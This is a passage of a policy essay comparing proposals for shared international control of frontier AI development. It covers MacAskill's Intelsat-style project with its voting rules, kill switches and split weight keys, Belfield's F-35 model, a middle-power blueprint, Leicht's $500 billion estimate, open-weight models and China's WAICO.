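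The United States shared control of Intelsat voluntarily. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds that it had the technology and money to build the system alone, and had committed to an international one before consulting anybody. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, which would have to allow ground stations on their territory. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they could not, and negotiated the best deal available.

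Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969. Its membership eventually grew from 15 countries to 170, according to Pelton, and American control shrank as membership grew. The interim agreement obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent rules, and the other members used it to demand a bigger say. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview on Comsat History that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia worked out a compromise in 1970, and the new rules took effect in 1973.

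Under those rules, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Article IX*, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A proposal passed if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes backed it, or if all but three governors did, whatever share of the votes the supporters held. Because of the second route, the United States could no longer block a decision that nearly everyone else wanted. Comsat also lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979.

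From the mid-1980s Washington encouraged private companies to compete with Intelsat, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic. Members turned Intelsat into a private company in July 2001, when Comsat owned 21.8%, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. SES, a rival based in Luxembourg, bought Intelsat in 2025.

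MacAskill copies the idea of an interim agreement. Under his proposal, coalition members would settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. An interim agreement suited the partners in the 1960s because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink and Europe's position to improve. But if AGI makes the American economy pull away, as Davidson fears, the partners would have less to offer in the second negotiation than in the first. They would do better to fix the permanent terms before the project trains anything.

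### Counting the votes

Most decisions in MacAskill's plan need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone and none could pass against its wishes.

The main text of the note sets a higher threshold for major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). His draft treaty lists these decisions, including which company builds the models, what limits apply to the values the company trains into them, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, how to enforce the rules and whether to amend the treaty. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together stop the project from releasing a model.

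The partners can block major decisions but can do little else. They could not deploy a model that the United States wanted to hold back, or punish it for breaking the treaty, because the United States can also block major decisions, including enforcement. Starting a training run is not a major decision, so it would need only American votes, unless the safety policy, which members must agree by a two-thirds vote, restricts it.

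The draft treaty at the end of the note is weaker than the main text because it requires two-thirds of the votes on major decisions but not the founders' agreement. That would matter little if all equity carried votes, because the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, nearly everything the other eight founders have. But the treaty gives no votes to companies' equity. If companies bought all 23% on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds.

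Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen, which seems unlikely. The bigger danger is at the start, before the project has sold that equity, when nobody can vote with it. The note also leaves unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, since those countries are not members.

| Equity that votes | American share of votes | Further points needed for two-thirds |
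|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.7 |
| All but the 10 for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 |
| All but the 23 for later buyers | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' 67 points only | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases, the draft treaty would let Washington take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. MacAskill probably did not intend this, because his summary calls the American share "52% of votes". Putting the founders' agreement back into the treaty would solve the problem. So would Intelsat's method, which counted the votes a proposal had beyond those of the largest member, so the United States always needed partners, however large its share.

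### Kill switches

Voting alone won't stop a member that ignores the results. MacAskill worries in particular that the United States might take full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI, so he would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. Canada or Japan could then stop machines in Texas as well as those on their own soil.

How much protection this gives depends on the switch's design, which the plan does not specify. If the switch sends a command to stop, American troops could enter the site, disconnect it from outside networks and keep the machines running. A switch that shut the chips down unless the partners sent a new authorisation every few hours would be harder to defeat, because cutting the cables would disable the machines. Even so, American engineers designed most of these chips and might eventually remove the lock once they had the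 machines.

The switches would also control only the project's own machines. Anyone who had already copied the weights could run the model in commercial data centres, because the treaty restricts training outside the project but leaves commercial machines in place. The United States has far more of these machines than its partners.

If nine governments each have a shutdown switch, one could use it by mistake, under pressure from an enemy, or to win a trade dispute, and a hacker who broke into one government's system could also trigger it. If each switch had an independent 1% chance a year of being used wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6% a year. Requiring any two governments to act together would cut this to about 0.3%. But a partner that saw American troops moving in would then have to convince a second government in time.

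In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept shared kill switches. He offers an alternative suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding country owns a fixed share of the project's chips and can destroy that share if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. No country could then destroy the whole project on its own, and one that destroyed its chips would lose its own investment.

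If ownership followed equity, the partners' threat to destroy chips would also be weaker, because all eight together could destroy only 15% of them and the United States could carry on with most of the rest. Each partner would do better to own the chips on its own territory, because the eight could then destroy half.

### Splitting the weights

The third safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of what is needed to unlock them, so that two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, would have to agree. The weights would be unusable without the key, which is a very long secret number. The footnotes suggest Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits the key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it and a smaller group learns nothing about it.

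The simplest version needs two holders to recover the key. If the key is 7, the project draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three people one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

For six holders out of nine, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to fix:

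y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The project picks the five a's at random and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the key, but five cannot. Real systems use very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic so that the points reveal nothing about the key's size.

If the same four countries refused to unlock a model, the United States and its four intelligence partners would have only five pieces and could not read it. But six partners could unlock it without the United States, because any six pieces would be enough, regardless of votes. The United States would be unlikely to agree to that. The project could instead encrypt the file so that opening it required two keys. The United States would hold one, and any five of the other eight founders could rebuild the other.

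Encryption protects a model's weights much better in storage than in use. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run them, so the weights of an AI that does research day and night are always decrypted somewhere. Whoever controls that building could try to copy them. Chips that protect data during processing would help only if the partners trusted the mostly American companies that make them. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

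Splitting the weights also does not stop the United States from training the model again, because the American engineers who built it would still know how. At the current rate of progress in training efficiency, eight months after a break-up the American half of the machines could train an equally good model as fast as the whole network trained the first. If Washington took over commercial chips too, it would need less time. The safeguards would give the partners months to respond, and they would need to plan that response beforehand.

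### Belfield's alternative

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership that asks much less of the United States. It is the last of four institutions that he thinks governments could build up over years or decades:

1. National regulators would assess frontier training runs before they start, audit large data centres and decide whether a finished model is safe to release.
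2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, would check that countries' rules meet a common standard.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regulator could not import the most advanced chips.
4. The United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together.

Belfield draws the fourth from the programme for the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with money from Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway. Partners are grouped into tiers by how much they pay, and their tier affects when they get the aircraft and how much technology they receive.

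| | MacAskill | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members vote, with 52% for the United States | The American government, after informing or consulting allies |
| What allies can block | Major decisions, if four founders object | Nothing formally, but they can withdraw |
| Where the data centres are | Half in the United States | All in the United States, under American security |
| What allies get | Profits, votes and pieces of the key | Access to the models, and possibly licensed copies |

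Belfield rejects formal votes because they could bring deadlock or leave the American government in a minority. He thinks allies would still have influence, because they would agree terms before joining, could raise objections and could always leave. The threat to leave is strong while the project still needs an ally's money or chipmaking machines, but much weaker once the money is spent and the machines are running. Belfield's own account of the Manhattan Project illustrates the risk. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States denied them access to the atomic bomb after the war.

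His plan could give allies more control than MacAskill's in one respect. He suggests that the project might give a trained model's weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating country, under monitoring to prevent copying. If Washington later withdrew the model, a British licensee would still have the weights on its own machines. However, a cautious American government would probably refuse to license the newest models.

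Belfield also gives a practical reason for building in one country, which is that training is slower when the chips are far apart. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out this way. MacAskill's project would have the same problem, because half its machines would be abroad. It could avoid the delay by training only at American sites and using the foreign half to run finished models, but the partners would then lose much of their leverage over the next model.

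### Would the United States agree?

MacAskill's first reason for Washington to join is that partners would share the cost. The founders would pay in proportion to their equity, so the eight partners would together contribute $150 billion to a $1 trillion project. That is less than a quarter of what the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in AI in 2026, so the money is unlikely to persuade those companies.

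Chips give the United States a better reason to join such a treaty. The treaty could give it priority access to advanced chips and memory, get ASML to expand production, and stop its partners from selling to countries outside the agreement. The United States needed nothing comparable from its allies to launch satellites. But TSMC, the most important supplier, is in Taiwan, which would not be a founder. MacAskill also expects foreign researchers to be more willing to work on a project that their own governments help to run.

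Allies could also make threats, although threats to withhold chips or supply China have the weaknesses already described. MacAskill thinks these threats would be more believable if governments expected AI to transform the world within a year or two, because countries that feared losing everything would take greater risks. Washington would also offer more to secure the project. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as roughly as important as electricity, which would make an agreement less likely.

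The United States currently has strong reasons to refuse shared control. The White House wants American dominance and has kept Pax Silica free of binding rules. Sharing control would mean giving up control over the release of models that American companies can already build without help, and letting foreign leaders switch off machines on American soil. Sharing military secrets would also be difficult. In the 1960s, armed forces launched their own satellites and left Intelsat to carry ordinary calls and television. Military and civilian uses of a general AI model cannot easily be separated in this way, because the same abilities serve medicine, cyberattacks and weapons research. An American government might still agree if it thought a project of its own would provoke China into a war, or if voters feared what one president could do with such a project.

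The companies would also have to accept the treaty, because it would end their independent frontier training. Letting them buy equity might win some of them over. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, partly because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars.

### Would a shared project be too slow?

The F-35 programme supports MacAskill's worry about bureaucracy, since it became notorious for delays and overspending, as Belfield notes.

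Intelsat's record is more mixed. Governments set it up in two years, and it covered the world five years later. It was quick because only a few countries negotiated, one company managed the work and the United States had a majority on everyday matters. According to GAO, by the 1990s Intelsat's managers thought decision-making among governments was too slow for a fast-changing market. Pelton puts more of the blame on its owners, mostly national telephone monopolies, which often kept the savings from cheaper satellites instead of passing them on to customers.

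MacAskill would avoid delay as early Intelsat did, by letting the United States make most decisions alone. The more decisions it makes alone, the faster the project moves and the less control its partners have. Intelsat's sixty-day limit was one compromise between speed and shared control. An AI project could use a shorter limit for routine contracts and building work, where delay costs money. A limit on decisions to release a model would defeat the purpose of sharing control, because partners who thought the model dangerous could not hold out once the limit expired.

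MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it is more likely that AI's self-improvement will be less explosive than he feared, and that companies will make AI safe because their customers demand it. If he is right about both, there would be less reason to replace well-regulated private companies, and the loss of speed would be harder to justify.

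## Could other countries build advanced AI without the United States?

MacAskill's and Belfield's plans both need US consent, which Washington has little reason to give at present. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries other than the two superpowers could train frontier models together without that consent. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at Oxford, which published the paper. The paper calls the partners "bridge powers", meaning countries that have AI researchers, data and computers but are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

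In their account, if these countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, restrict the service or build its own values into the system, but if they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces fall behind.

The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. If a frontier programme cost $20 billion a year, ten equal partners would each pay $2 billion and get the whole model. Sharing inference costs would save little, because they grow with the number of users.

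### People, data and bets

According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and the partnership could "call home" many of them with good salaries and a mission they believe in. Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 names from Google Scholar's list of researchers tagged "machine learning". Someone born in India who has spent twenty years at a company in California counts towards the 87, and so would someone from Iran or Russia. Citation counts also miss much of frontier developers' best engineering, which they keep secret. The figure includes anyone with some tie outside the two superpowers, and far fewer researchers would move.

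Partners would also share data. Most training text is already public, but paying experts to write and label examples is the expensive part, and partners could split the cost. Some companies might contribute their own data in return for early access.

The partnership would bet on methods that need less compute, especially for reasoning and reliability, rather than try to match American spending. These methods would matter most if building bigger models stopped yielding gains. Leicht thinks such bets are unlikely to succeed, because a developer with more chips and staff would probably find a new method first. Even if the partners found it first, a rival with ten times their compute could gain more from it once the idea leaked.

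The blueprint's institutional models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members make proportional contributions and share the results, and Airbus, which European governments backed against American aircraft makers. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that these models would need significant changes to move fast enough. Airbus had decades to catch up with rivals whose aircraft changed slowly. It also bought American engines for its first airliner, much as an AI partnership would have to buy American chips.

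### Is there enough compute?

The blueprint says that existing and planned machines could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It assumed the EU would have five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU now plans seven sites, but most are smaller, and they will probably open after 2027.

The table compares them with American sites. The American figures are based on about 2 kW per chip, as at Abilene a year ago, with each chip counted as 2.3 H100s.

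| Computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Seven gigafactories when they open (minimum) | 220,000 |
| Seven gigafactories at full size (minimum) | 600,000 |
| OpenAI's Abilene site, late 2026 | about 900,000 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | about 1.4 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, end of 2025 | up to 4 million |

If those three developers have kept pace with the world's growth, together they now have up to 13 million H100-equivalents, or 22 times what the gigafactories will have at full size. Other allies, such as Australia and South Korea, have barely started building. The planned French campus would add more, but foreign investors would pay for much of it, and the blueprint advises against relying on foreign-owned machines.

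The partners could still manage one big training run. At half their rated speed, 600,000 H100s would need about 39 days to do 10²⁷ calculations, the threshold above which MacAskill's project would control training. That assumes no other customer was using the chips and the seven sites could work as one, although training slows when chips are far apart. Frontier developers also use their chips for experiments, failed runs and the AI agents that write their code. The blueprint's compute claim is therefore plausible for one good model, probably late in the decade, but much weaker for a programme that has to keep releasing new ones.

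Projections of training costs also differ widely. Abecassis and colleagues start from a $480 million training run in 2025 and multiply the cost by 2.4 each year, which gives $6.6 billion in 2028. Their figure for 2026 is $1.15 billion, but they note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion as early as that year.

### Leicht's $500 billion project

By June, when the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5, Leicht had long been sceptical that middle powers should build frontier models. In "The Moonshot", he estimates what a serious attempt would take. He calls his figures guesses that might be off by a lot, but expects them to be the right order of magnitude.

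| Item, over four years | $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips in secure data centres (5–6 GW) | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies' teams and technology | 25 |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers at the start | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

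The items add up to roughly $500 billion, less than what the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in AI in 2026. Some of the estimates are rough. For example, Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but they would cost under $5 billion at the $5 million to $8 million a year he proposes.

The chip estimate matters more, and it looks low. Three million current-generation chips are equivalent to about 6.8 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average of at most 1.3 million each at the end of 2025, and a developer that grew from there at the worldwide rate would pass 6.8 million around the middle of 2027. The project would have far fewer users to serve, but it would receive its chips over four years while its rivals kept growing.

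Treasuries would pay most of the cost and own the resulting company in return. Leicht proposes running it like an American developer, with a small group of founders in charge and a senior official from each government handling the politics. He thinks it could release a frontier model within about two years if all went well.

Getting chips is harder than raising money. The project would have to buy them from Nvidia, and Washington could stop the sale with an export rule. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the partners would respond to a block by withholding the lithography machines, materials and memory that American AI also needs. The threat would worry Nvidia most, and Nvidia could lobby Washington to leave the project alone.

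This is a better use of chokepoints than most, since the partners would ask only to keep buying chips. But the memory comes from South Korea and many of the materials from Japan, and Leicht doubts either country would join. The partners' leverage would therefore rest mostly on Dutch machines, which rely on an American light source. The strategy also works best while American officials dismiss the project, which is a problem for founders who have to persuade top researchers that it will succeed.

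The other danger is that voters turn against the project, because they would pay for it for about two years before seeing any results, while AI became less popular. The $80 billion would fund measures such as electricity subsidies and payments to people who lose out. Leicht describes it as effectively a package of bribes, though smaller than what governments spent during the pandemic and the energy crisis.

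He rejects a cheaper version, in which a country relies on a developer that trails by several months. He argues that if Washington withholds its best models, the developer cannot see or copy them, and second place gives the country little protection. If Washington keeps selling, the country might as well buy. This argument leaves out temporary cutoffs. In June, American models were unavailable for eighteen days, and a slightly weaker domestic model would have been very useful during that time.

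Leicht expects governments to refuse the project. He still takes it seriously because he now sees more evidence for the two premises that would justify it: that the newest models give a decisive advantage, and that Washington will not reliably share them. If both are true, he thinks a country without a frontier model would be at the mercy of those that have one.

### Building on open-weight models

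A much cheaper route is to use a model that someone else has paid to train. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* (2026) explains that anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own machines. A truly open-source model also comes with its code and training data, which few developers release.

The blueprint estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months on some abilities and by more than six months overall. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap at about three months on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one was about six months behind the closed models. The gap has not widened over the past year, despite the concern in the blueprint that it would.

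Customers have already switched to Chinese models on a large scale. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that these models' share of American companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from about 11% before February to over 30%. One American start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the June suspension. The Chinese models cost 60 to 90% less than the best American ones, so price probably explains at least as much of the change as fear of another cut-off.

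Abecassis and colleagues raise several objections. Some licences restrict how models can be used. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, forbids most military uses. As models become more dangerous, security agencies may stop developers from publishing them. And only the leader earns the money to pay for the next advance.

The second objection is the most serious, and it applies to Beijing as well as Washington. Weights already downloaded stay usable, but a Chinese company could choose not to release its next model. Raschka's three-month figure also compares open models only with publicly available closed ones. Anthropic gave a few American firms its Mythos model months before others, so the gap between open models and the most advanced ones is larger. A model trained in China may also have values or hidden weaknesses that a buyer cannot easily find.

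A three-month-old model is nearly always good enough for a ministry or hospital, but not for a cyber defence agency facing attackers with newer tools. A group of middle powers could cover most of what ministries and hospitals need by jointly testing open models, removing what they dislike and adding their own languages, for a tiny fraction of Leicht's $500 billion.

### What middle powers have done together

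Canada has made the strongest call for joint action. In January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should work together against coercion by stronger states. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* (2026) applied this idea to AI, urging the EU to start a club with countries such as Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to share research costs.

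In June, an unnamed policy adviser said at an event in Ottawa that there had so far been hardly any follow-up to the speech, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026). The same week, at the G7 summit, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

In the autumn, twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, jointly called for measures to control frontier models (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026). Britain did not sign, though Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to lead efforts towards a global agreement. After the statement, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. Canadian foreign-policy experts also pressed for a "Middle Power Charter" at the Canada–EU summit in Montreal (Tapscott,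 *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, 2026).

None of these steps funds a shared model. The signatories of the joint statement spend very little by calling for rules on models that other countries build.

### China's rival organisation

China has created WAICO, a more formal body than Pax Silica. WAICO has a founding agreement, a headquarters in Shanghai, a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Pax Silica has none of these. WAICO's council can also admit observers and set up working groups.

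The 29 founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus and Serbia (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Iran, Tanzania and Georgia (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) gives a total of 38 for August. In the autumn, Pakistan's foreign minister told his Senate that about 50 countries had joined, according to the Syrian news agency SANA.

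The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's agreement requires little of members and offers them little. The summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) refers to cooperation and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither source mentions a right to chips or models.

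President Xi made the most concrete offer, pledging 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). That is 1,000 places a year, or about 36 a year for each of the other 28 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) if no other country received any. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and models (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* (2026)). Members evidently do not have that access yet. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), a European critique, calls China's bid to lead AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

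Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap, downloadable models near the frontier strengthen China's diplomacy because poorer countries can use them at once. These models are WAICO's main attraction, but a government can download Kimi without joining. WAICO also offers no route to building advanced AI independently of both superpowers. In November, China's ambassador in Washington even invited the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* (2026)).

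### A real project or a bargaining position?

Abecassis and colleagues say their proposed partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, partly because its models would be "valuable cards" in negotiations. Leicht thinks a project that falls short ends up as a weak company dependent on subsidies.

A project can fail to produce frontier AI and still win concessions from Washington, but only if it looks capable of succeeding, which American officials can easily judge from budgets and chip orders. In the 1960s, Europe had no credible rival to Intelsat to use as leverage. Seven gigafactories that open with a quarter of the compute at Abilene would not worry American officials much either.

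Open-weight models weaken the American threat to withhold AI, which helps other countries even if they have no credible threat of their own. Suppose again that losing the newest American models would cost South Korea $20 billion over a year. If an open model could do 90% of the same work, the loss would fall to $2 billion, and Washington would have much less bargaining power.

The governments' behaviour suggests that most of them want better terms. Norway and Finland, which led the October statement, belong to Pax Silica, as do Australia, Singapore and the UAE, which signed the statement. Indonesia is seeking benefits from both blocs, according to The Korea Times, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. "Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a similarly limited goal, arguing that middle powers cannot match the superpowers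 individually but can together preserve "meaningful technological agency".

American conduct could change this. Leicht thinks that another episode or two like the one in June might persuade even Britain, Japan and South Korea to join a frontier project. Washington can therefore best prevent a rival project by giving its allies access they can count on.
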